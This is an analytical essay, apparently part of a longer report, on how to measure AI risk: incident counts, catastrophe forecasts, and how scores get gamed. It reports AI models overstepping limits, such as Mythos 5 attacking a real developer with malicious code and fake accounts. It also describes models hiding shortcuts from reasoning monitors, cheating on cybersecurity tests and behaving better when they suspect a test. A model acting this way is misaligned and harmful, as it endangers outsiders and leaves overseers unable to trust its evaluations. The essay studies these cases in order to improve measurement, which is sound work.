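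Neither deadline would have done much about the delays at Anthropic, because both run from when the developer learns of an incident, not from when it happens. The laws also leave out most of the incidents in the databases. TIME notes that only the most serious or safety-critical incidents meet the reporting threshold in California and the European Union. California's law covers, for example, a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The false tip in Philadelphia almost certainly falls below the threshold, as do nearly all deepfake scams. Official figures could therefore become a useful series for severe incidents at large developers, but they can't replace a wider count.

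### What quiet years show about catastrophe

Even a complete count would say little about catastrophes that have never happened. Suppose the probability of an AI catastrophe is p in each year. The chance of seeing none in n years is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Any higher risk would make such a long quiet period unlikely. Taking logarithms gives:

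n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is roughly −p, so:

upper bound on p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that the annual risk is below 1% would take about 300 years without a catastrophe, and showing that it meets Stuart Russell's limit of one in a hundred million would take about 300 million years. The four years since ChatGPT appeared are too few for the approximation, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 53% on the annual risk. Hardly anyone believes that the risk has been that high, so the absence of a catastrophe so far doesn't settle any real disagreement.

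Counting conversations instead of years doesn't solve this problem. If people have had a trillion conversations with AI and none caused a catastrophe, the upper bound on the risk is three in a trillion per conversation. At that rate, another trillion conversations would still lead to three catastrophes on average.

The rule also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is implausible for a technology that changes so quickly. When the risk varies, a quiet period limits only the sum of the yearly risks, again to about 3 (if each is measured as −ln(1 − p)). Suppose the risk doubles every year. The latest year then always accounts for at least half of the sum, or 1.5, and the upper bound for that year is:

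1 − e^(−1.5) ≈ 78%

No number of harmless years would lower it, because years with weak models are poor evidence about a year with much stronger ones.

An index based on past harm usually understates expected harm. If there is a 1% chance each year of an event that kills a million people, expected deaths are 10,000 a year, but about nine decades in ten will pass without such an event. The index would look excellent until the event happened, and would worsen only when it was too late to be useful. Forecasters try to estimate such risks in advance.

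### Near misses

Near misses, in which something went wrong but caused little or no harm, are far more common than disasters and could give an earlier warning, which is why airlines collect reports of them. The OECD's category of AI hazards includes near misses, but also news stories about harms that might happen in future, so a count of hazards partly measures concern about future harm.

Safety researchers have long disagreed about whether small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, estimated that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Many companies concluded that they could prevent disasters by reducing small accidents. Critics reply that disasters often have different causes from small accidents. BP's refinery in Texas City had a low rate of personal injuries, but that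 rate was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion, and one killed 15 people there in 2005.

Heinrich's ratio was for accidents of the same kind, and in that form the idea is more plausible. For one kind of failure:

expected serious accidents = number of near misses × chance that a near miss escalates

A fall in near misses may not show progress if each one becomes more likely to escalate into a serious accident. For example, if near misses fall from 300 to 150 but the chance of escalation rises from 1 in 300 to 1 in 100, expected serious accidents rise from 1 to 1.5. More capable models could raise that chance because they can do more damage before anyone stops them.

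The break-ins during Anthropic's tests provide evidence for both sides. Anthropic traced them to two faults it had already reported in milder forms: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness. For example, Claude Mythos Preview had searched for user credentials during earlier work. The smaller incidents therefore showed what kind of failure to expect but not how severe it could become, and Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of the severity either.

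Investigators can also replay an AI near miss, which they can't do with an aircraft. In one of the break-ins, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it identified its target as real. When Anthropic restarted the model from earlier points in the transcript, it usually carried on attacking. The good outcome may therefore have been luck, but a count of outcomes would record only that the model stopped.

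Replays can also show a trend, because investigators can put different models in the same situation. In a simulated version of another break-in, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. This comparison doesn't depend on press coverage, reporting laws or how much the models are used. However, the newer models took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate against real targets could be quite different.

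## Using the estimated probability of catastrophe as the index

Past incidents provide little evidence about catastrophes that have never happened, so some publishers track an estimate of how likely such a catastrophe is. The clearest version is the probability of a specific harm within a set period, such as the chance that AI kills at least 10% of the world's population by 2050.

Such a number has a unit. A probability of 4% is twice a probability of 2%, whoever estimates it and in whichever edition it appears. It also needs no weights, because each piece of evidence counts by how much it changes the probability. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

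new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming / chance of the evidence if it isn't)

Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 2%, which is odds of 1 to 49. A new test result is then published that is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. The odds become 2 to 49, and the probability rises to 3.9%. The forecaster can update on a new law or a whistleblower's report in the same way.

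A probability can also be turned into expected harm. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain capabilities. Multiplying each risk by 100,000 gives 300 expected deaths a year without those capabilities and 1,500 with them. But no instrument measures such a probability, so its usefulness as an index depends on how people estimate it.

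### Minutes to midnight

The business school IMD publishes a clock on which midnight is the point where uncontrolled artificial general intelligence could do significant harm. It stood at 29 minutes to midnight in 2024 and at 18 in 2026. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds and combine what they find with expert opinion. They look at how sophisticated AI is, how independently it acts and how far it can affect the physical world. They also look at regulation and companies' safety policies. The reasons for the latest reading include four major model releases within 25 days and American pressure on AI companies to remove safeguards.

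IMD calls the reading on this clock symbolic and does not claim to predict anything, so no future event could show that the right reading was 25. A minute on the clock does not stand for a length of time or a probability. Like letter grades, the readings can be ranked, but the differences between them can't be measured. A reader can conclude that IMD's staff are more worried than in 2024, but not that the danger has grown by any particular amount.

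Such clocks are modeled on the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. It started at seven minutes to midnight and reached 85 seconds in January 2026. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 was probably the closest the world has come to nuclear war, but it ended before the Bulletin reacted, so the clock stayed at seven minutes. Since 2007 the Bulletin has counted climate change as well. Both clocks draw attention to a danger, which is largely their purpose, but neither measures it.

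### Panels of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting competitions, for actual probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes its ninth wave, from May and June 2026. One question concerned a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median experts answered:

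| Assumed AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The estimated risk is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for the two later dates, and more than twelve times as high for 2030.

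LEAP also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put the probability at 62%, the median superforecaster at 70% and the median member of the public at 35%. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event would happen by 2035, assuming it happens at all.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk. Assuming no further measures against AI risk, the panel put the probability of a catastrophic outcome within five years at 10% or more for 18 of them. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities. Assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures, the panel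 still put the probability above 10% for five of the 24 risks.

These figures are far above LEAP's 0.3% for 2030, but the two studies define catastrophe differently. LEAP counts only events that kill more than 800 million people, while the Delphi study counts any event that causes a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a collapse of democratic norms. The Delphi study also reports means, which a few very worried experts can pull up, whereas LEAP reports medians.

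The Delphi answers can't be combined into one probability either. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If the catastrophes always occurred together, it would be 10%. The categories overlap, since a bioweapon made with AI belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, so the combined probability is presumably somewhere in between.

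### Forecasts by AI models

The Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) replaces the panel with AI models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, each model searches the web every week, chooses what to read and submits probabilities with a short rationale. The ensemble is the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with no more than one from each model family. In September 2026, the four were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The published figure is the median of their probabilities, which is the average of the middle two.

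The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the first readings for an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity. They are cumulative, but they can be converted into an average risk per year:

| Horizon | Probability by then | Average yearly risk since the previous horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| End of 2030 | 0.47% | 0.14% |
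| End of 2050 | 6% | 0.29% |
| End of 2100 | 12.3% | 0.14% |

The models' estimates thus imply that the yearly risk will peak between 2031 and 2050. Their figure for 2050 is three times the figure LEAP's experts gave for a similar question. Individual models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra).

AIRO also produces conditional forecasts. The models forecast a best score of 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. Given a higher score, at the 75th percentile of each model's own forecast, their estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of 1.42, which would take the reading from 0.47% to about 0.67%.

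Four models are worth less than four independent experts if they make the same mistakes. For an average of n forecasts:

variance of the error = σ²·(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

Here σ² is the variance of one model's error and ρ is the correlation between the errors of any two models. If ρ is 0.8, four models together are as accurate as 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models could never raise that number above 1.25.

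Nobody knows the value of ρ, but there are signs that it is high. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The middle 90% of models gave answers between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the middle 90% of 1,321 AI researchers asked the same question. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgments. If models mostly repeat published estimates, AIRO partly measures people's opinions, including those of the LEAP panel.

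### How wording and membership move the number

A survey of AI researchers shows how much wording matters. The median researcher put 5% on extinction or similar disempowerment from AI. When the question specified human inability to control AI as the cause, the median was 10%, although this is only one way the broader event could happen. Different researchers answered the two versions, which may explain some of the contradiction. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers found wording effects in early editions and now keep the questions almost identical from one survey to the next, so that the wording can't cause a change between them.

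Definitions can also exclude events that seem to qualify. LEAP's median expert saw a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released. Financial thresholds raise similar problems. A reader of *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, a comparison of forecasting questions, asked whether the roughly $1 trillion impact on technology companies after the Chinese model DeepSeek became popular would count as a disaster. Most of the questions excluded it explicitly, but two didn't.

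A threshold that deaths or money can reach also contains an exchange rate between the two:

| Forecast | Threshold | Damage that counts as much as one death |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, major harm event | 50 deaths or $100 billion | $2 billion |
| AIRO, one of its harm levels | 100,000 deaths or $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Delphi study, catastrophic harm | 1 million deaths or $100 billion | $100,000 |

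Probability indices therefore still have the problem of substitutability, but it lies in the definition of harm rather than in the weights, where more readers would notice it. Saeri and colleagues concede that their thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent, and that small changes to the scale could move a risk across the 10% line.

The choice of forecasters matters even more, because well-informed groups disagree widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, domain experts who were worried about AI gave a 20% probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Discussion doesn't reliably close such gaps. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate,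 and the two groups' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI still differed by about a factor of ten.

Imagine a panel of 11 people at 20% and 11 at 0.12%, from which one sceptic resigns:

| Way of combining the answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.1% | 20% |
| Mean | 10.1% | 10.5% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.7% | 1.9% |

Real panels include people whose estimates fall between the extremes, so the median would rarely jump this far. A publisher should still calculate the trend only from people who answered both times.

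AIRO can't keep the same forecasters for long, since it always uses the highest-scoring models. With only four of them, one replacement can have a large effect. If a model that agreed with Opus 5 had replaced GPT-6 Astra in September, the reading for 2050 would have dropped from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%. Replacements may also make the reading drift upward over time. Kauk found that more expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, though newer models did not. Running the old and new ensembles side by side for a few weeks, as in chain-linking, would show how much of a change came from the line-up.

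### Multiplying out a chain of causes

Forecasters can give a probability without showing how they reached it. Probabilistic risk assessment, which Wisakanto and colleagues adapted for AI, breaks the estimate into steps that other people can check. In a nuclear power station, for example, engineers calculate the chance of each sequence of failures that could damage the reactor's core. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps the steps from hazard to harm for six AI risks, including cyberattacks and a sudden loss of control.

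Here is a chain with invented numbers for an epidemic that someone causes with the help of AI:

| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Groups that try to make a biological weapon each year | 20 |
| Share that get useful help from an AI model despite its safeguards | 30% |
| Share of those that succeed in making a dangerous agent | 5% |
| Share of those that release it | 50% |
| Share of releases that kill at least 100,000 people | 10% |

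expected epidemics per year = 20 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.015

That is roughly a 1.5% chance each year. Every indicator bears on a step in the chain. For example, jailbreak tests bear on the second step and tests of biological knowledge on the third. The arithmetic determines how much each affects the overall estimate.

The estimated level of risk is very uncertain. If each of the five values could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction and the errors are independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12 (3 to the power of √5), so the annual risk could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 16%. The trend can be more reliable than the level. If better safeguards reduce the share of groups that get help from 30% to 10% and the other values stay the same, the risk on this route falls by two thirds, whatever those values are.

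In practice something else usually does change, because more capable models also help the remaining groups more. The chain also covers only one route, and adding up all the known routes still leaves out those nobody has thought of. The field is also young. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, lists what rigorous modelling of this kind would require, and much of the list is open questions.

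### Checking forecasts that rarely come true

A weather forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain on hundreds of days can be checked by counting how many of those days were wet. Forecasts of catastrophe have no such record. Suppose one forecaster gives a 0.3% chance of catastrophe by 2030 and another gives 3%. If none occurs, the first will have given that outcome a 99.7% chance and the second 97%, so the result favours the first by a factor of only 1.03. It would take about 109 such periods without a catastrophe to favour the first by a factor of 20.

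*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that estimates of the probability of human extinction through AI have no proper basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, but human extinction through AI is too unlike any past event for that. There is also no theory from which to calculate its probability, as there is for dice. Stating a guess as a precise figure can lead policymakers to give it more weight than is justified.

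Governments do ask for such estimates in other fields. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the United States has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The comparison helps only partly because, unlike AI catastrophes, terrorist attacks have happened before. But a government that decides how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe is acting on some view of its likelihood, and stating that view makes it easier to criticise.

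Publishers can also score forecasters on related questions that resolve soon. LEAP's median expert predicted that Americans would report $25 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI for 2026 if AI progress was slow and $31 billion if it was rapid, up from nearly $21 billion in 2025. The official figure will provide an early check on these forecasts. In an earlier check, reported in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, human forecasters expected language models to match top virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test only after 2030, but models had already done so.

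AI models now do well on short-term forecasting questions. In July 2026, one model's results on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench were statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best forecasting bots with ten professionals. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, professionals had led by about 20 points.

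This is good evidence that AI models can weigh current news as well as skilled people do, but much weaker evidence that they can forecast catastrophes decades away. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* accepts that it is reasonable to doubt whether the skill carries over to difficult, unfamiliar questions. A forecaster could also do well on a hundred questions about elections and model releases while overestimating the risk of extinction tenfold, because none of those questions would expose the error.

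### When the probability falls but the danger doesn't

Even a well-founded probability can fall without the world becoming safer. One reason is that less time remains as a fixed end date approaches. In September 2026, AIRO's reading of 0.47% by the end of 2030 covered a little over four years. If the risk were the same every year, the reading would drop to about 0.25% by September 2028. A trend line therefore needs a horizon that moves with the date, such as the next five years.

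News about the speed of AI progress also changes the estimate. For example, a forecaster might accept the expert medians for 2050, a 5% risk of catastrophe with rapid progress and 1% with slow progress, and consider no other scenarios. If the forecaster sees a 50% chance of rapid progress, the overall risk is 3%. If AI research then runs into difficulties and the forecaster lowers that chance to 25%, the risk falls to 2%. The world may well be safer as a result, but developers have not become any better at controlling AI.

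The estimate can also fall because forecasters learn that the danger was smaller than they thought. Suppose that in 2026 they believe there is an even chance that a dangerous flaw is common in AI models. If it is common, the risk of catastrophe over the next five years is 4%, and if it is rare, the risk is close to zero, so they publish 2%. By 2028 researchers establish that the flaw is rare, and the figure drops almost to zero, even though nobody has made AI safer and the flaw was rare all along. A risk rating can also rise with uncertainty, as when Anthropic raised its rating for Claude Mythos 5.1 because it had become less certain.

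To separate learning from real change, forecasters can estimate the earlier risk again with what they know now:

| | Risk for 2026–2030 | Risk for 2028–2032 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated in 2026 | 2% | – |
| Estimated in 2028, if the flaw was always rare | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Estimated in 2028, if developers fixed a common flaw | 4% | 0.1% |

The published figures are 2% and then 0.1% in both cases, so only the revised estimate for 2026 shows whether AI became safer. To make that revision, forecasters would have to judge how dangerous the earlier period was at its start, without treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as proof that it was safe.

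The estimated probability of catastrophe also depends on how people are expected to respond to danger. Some LEAP forecasters thought that smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before anything killed 10% of humanity. If AI becomes more dangerous but governments also become more likely to react, the estimate may not change.

Conditional forecasts can separate some of these influences. If AIRO included a yearly question about the risk over the next five years at a fixed score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a falling estimate would suggest that precautions were improving relative to capability. Newer models would produce the later estimates, so the Forecasting Research Institute would also have to put the question to the older models to check whether the change in models had caused the fall.

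## How developers and models change the score without changing the risk

In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart warned that a statistical regularity tends to break down once a government uses it for control. The best-known wording of the idea came later from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, a model's refusal rate may track safety quite well until the developer can win customers or avoid regulation by raising it.

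Even if an indicator was valid at the start, it can improve without a fall in risk in at least five ways:

- A company publishes its good results and keeps the bad ones to itself.
- A developer trains its model on the test or on very similar material.
- A developer tests many variants of a model and publishes only the best score.
- Someone puts pressure on the organisation that calculates the index.
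- The model behaves better during a test than in ordinary use.

A company can mislead readers without saying anything false if it publishes only its favorable test results. Suppose a new model scores 10 points higher than the old one on five tests and 10 points lower on five others. If the company publishes only the first five, readers see an average gain of 10 points, although the average over all ten tests hasn't changed. Such apparent gains can raise any index that relies on companies' own disclosures, as the Future of Life Institute's partly does.

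A constant distortion doesn't affect a trend. If selective publication makes every one of a company's yearly scores 5 points too high, the change from year to year is still accurate. The trend becomes inaccurate when the distortion grows, which is likely if more customers and regulators pay attention to the index.

### The end of Doing Business

From 2003, the World Bank's Doing Business index scored how easy governments made it to run a business, including registering a company, getting a building permit and paying taxes. It eventually covered 190 economies. To make them comparable, the Bank based most indicators on a standard imaginary firm in each country's largest business city, or in two cities for the most populous countries.

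Governments had good reasons to want a high rank. They could advertise it to investors and voters, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of the data to decide which countries qualified for its money. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and Russia reached 28th in the 2020 edition. India climbed from 142nd place to 63rd between the 2015 and 2020 editions.

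Many of the reforms behind such rises were real, but governments could also target their reforms at the imaginary firm used in the index. Faster permits in Mumbai and Delhi raised India's score even if nothing changed in other cities. In 2015 the economists Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the index with surveys of actual firms and found that the official times were a poor guide to how long firms waited.

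The World Bank's Doing Business index ended because of pressure on the people who calculated it. The Bank suspended publication in August 2020 after reports of irregular changes to the data, and its review found them for four countries. Without these changes, China would have ranked 85th instead of 78th in the 2018 edition. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia would have ranked 63rd instead of 62nd and Azerbaijan 28th instead of 34th, while the United Arab Emirates' rank would not have changed.

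In September 2021, an investigation for the World Bank by the law firm WilmerHale found that the bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, and senior staff in the president's office had pressed the Doing Business team to improve China's rank. At the time, the bank was asking its member countries, including China, for more capital. Georgieva denied wrongdoing. WilmerHale also found that staff had altered data so that Saudi Arabia would replace Jordan as the most improved country. The bank had also been selling advice on improving the business climate to governments it ranked. It discontinued the index on the day it released the findings. The replacement, Business Ready, also surveys firms.

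The irregular changes moved countries by only a few places, so an outsider could hardly have told them apart from normal yearly movement. They became known because people inside the bank reported them.

### Picking the best of many variants

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote, is a well-studied case in AI. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores such that:

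chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. The site measures which answers people like, not how safe they are, but developers could use the same methods to raise a safety score.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests. They found that the site let some companies test unreleased variants privately and then publish only the score of the one they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 private variants to Meta, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. With the separate ranking for vision models, Meta's total was 43. (Several of these researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.)

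Testing many variants helps even if they are all equally good, because each score contains some luck. If the scores vary around the true value with a standard deviation of σ, then:

expected best score = true score + σ·m

If a developer tests several equally good variants and reports only the best score, that score will be too high on average by about 0.56 standard errors for two variants, 1.5 for ten and 2.0 for 27. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models scored between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so the standard error was about 10. With 27 identical copies, the best would have scored about 20 points too high on average.

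Two variants of a second model scored 1059 and 1097, and nine other models scored between them. It is less clear how much companies gained in practice. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another.

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrank to zero as new votes came in. It also said that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so they did not show a real difference. It added that every company could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model.

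New votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, as LMArena says, but they don't remove the advantage of a variant that appeals more to the site's voters. That advantage counts as progress only if the voters' taste is a good measure of quality. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to people. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a statement in which LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's reply to the study didn't address the incentive to submit dozens of models and publish only the best score.

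The rules have since become stricter. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a company must confirm in writing that the model it tests is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, the site removes the model until it can retest it. The site has logged every change to its method since July 2025, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The study had also urged the operators to ban private testing unless companies published every score, but they did not. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* allows all companies to test several variants before release and receive the results privately.

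A developer can raise its score on a safety benchmark by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose 20 versions all refuse 90% of harmful requests, and the developer tests each on a different set of 500 prompts. The best result will be about 92.5% on average. If the previous model also refused 90% but the developer tested only one version of it, the score will appear to improve by about 2.5 points even though the refusal rate hasn't changed.

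### Training towards the test

Singh and colleagues also trained versions of a model with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena and tested them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts drawn from the site. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that the result doesn't show what would happen in the site's real vote, because ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge. That objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a test score can more than double without a similar gain elsewhere.

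Training can also change how much of a model's misconduct an indicator picks up. Suppose a developer penalises a model for taking shortcuts, and the penalty also applies to the reasoning the model writes before answering. The model may then learn to stop mentioning shortcuts instead of to stop taking them. For example, the share of runs with a shortcut it openly discusses might fall from 30% to 10% after training, while the share with an unmentioned shortcut rises from 10% to 30%. The model would still take shortcuts in 40% of runs.

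An index that counted shortcuts by reading the model's reasoning would record a fall of two thirds. This could happen even if the developer wanted only to improve the model, not the score. Later readings would also be less reliable, because the reasoning would show less of what the model did.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, can distort a score even if the developer reports everything honestly and has never trained on the test. The rate of misconduct in a test is:

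measured rate = a·(rate when the model suspects a test) + (1 − a)·(rate when it doesn't)

where a is the share of runs in which the model suspects a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 60% of runs when it suspects nothing and never when it does. If a rises from 2% to 90% between one generation and the next, the measured rate falls from about 59% to 6%. In ordinary use, where the model suspects nothing, the rate is 60% both times.

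Evaluation awareness threatens trends because it tends to grow as models become more capable. If it stayed the same, it would distort the level of the score but not its direction. A model that is better at spotting inconsistencies in a computer system is also better at spotting that the system is fake. The growth isn't steady, though. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 was less likely than the older Sonnet 4.5 to raise, unprompted, the possibility that it was being tested.

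An incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026 led to the most detailed evidence so far. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model instead targeted a real software developer unconnected to the test. It submitted malicious code to the developer's project and created fake accounts to press for its approval. The developer never accepted the code, and the institute found no actual harm.

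Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the incident without internet access. They gave each model a summary of the earlier work, with up to 16 added pieces of information suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. With all 16, Mythos 5 still continued the attack in every run. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in three of 25 runs.

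The models also answered questions separately from the task. Given about four of the added pieces of information, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the task, but it kept attacking when it returned to the work. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, did not attack. An index based on models' answers to ethical questions would have rated those six far too well.

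To find out how common such behaviour was, the institute then built 100 new simulated scenarios. These are the shares of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, along with the main reason the model gave when it held back:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
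| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly refrained from attacking because an attack looked too difficult. A more capable model with the same tendencies might have attacked.

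The Claude models released after Mythos 5 did much better than it did. One possible explanation is better alignment training, which Anthropic suggests may have contributed, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The newer models' stated reasons fit this explanation, since they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task.

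The newer models may instead have recognised the test. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did this much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that they can't confidently attribute the fall to better alignment. The models' stated reasons don't show which explanation is right, because a model that suspects its conduct is being tested may also be more likely to write about harm.

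Both explanations could be partly true. Comparing only the runs in which a model shows no sign of suspicion could help separate them, but few such runs may remain for the newest models, and a model can suspect a test without writing that down. When the institute asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, the model identified it as an alignment test 45% of the time, far more often than it had raised the idea while working. The fall from 60% to nearly zero is therefore good evidence of how these models behave in such tests, but much weaker evidence of how they would behave elsewhere.

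Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it believed its target wasn't real, in which case 32% overstates the danger. But Mythos 5 wrongly described a real developer as simulated during the original incident, so a model that believes its target is fake can still be dangerous. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misconduct as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation.

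Cheating on capability tests can distort an index in the same direction. In July 2026 the institute reported that every model it had tested sometimes tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. If evaluators don't catch a successful attempt, the model appears more capable than it is, and an index that combines capability with safeguards, such as Concordia AI's, will overstate the risk.

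### Defences and their limits

Private test items make it harder to train towards a test. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they stay out of training data. But a tester usually has to send the items to the developer's servers to get the model's answers. According to Singh and colleagues, companies that connect their models to Chatbot Arena in this way can collect every prompt the site sends them. Items can therefore leak after the first use unless the developer agrees not to keep them. Keeping items private also prevents outsiders from checking whether they are any good.

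Replacing items regularly limits the damage from leaks, but it breaks the series unless the publisher runs old and new items side by side. Gray Swan gets new attacks from public competitions in which people try to break anonymous models. In a competition in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and about 2.8% succeeded. A developer can't easily prepare a model for attacks that nobody has invented yet, but the supply of new attacks depends on how many people take part and how skilled they are, so the difficulty of the test can vary between competitions.

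Outside testers who publish everything prevent developers from hiding bad results. Gray Swan says it runs each new release on its benchmarks and publishes every result. Singh and colleagues wanted Chatbot Arena to publish the scores of all variants permanently and to limit each company to, say, three variants at a time. But outside testers don't solve evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test whoever runs it. They may also depend on the companies for access or income, much as the World Bank depended on its members.

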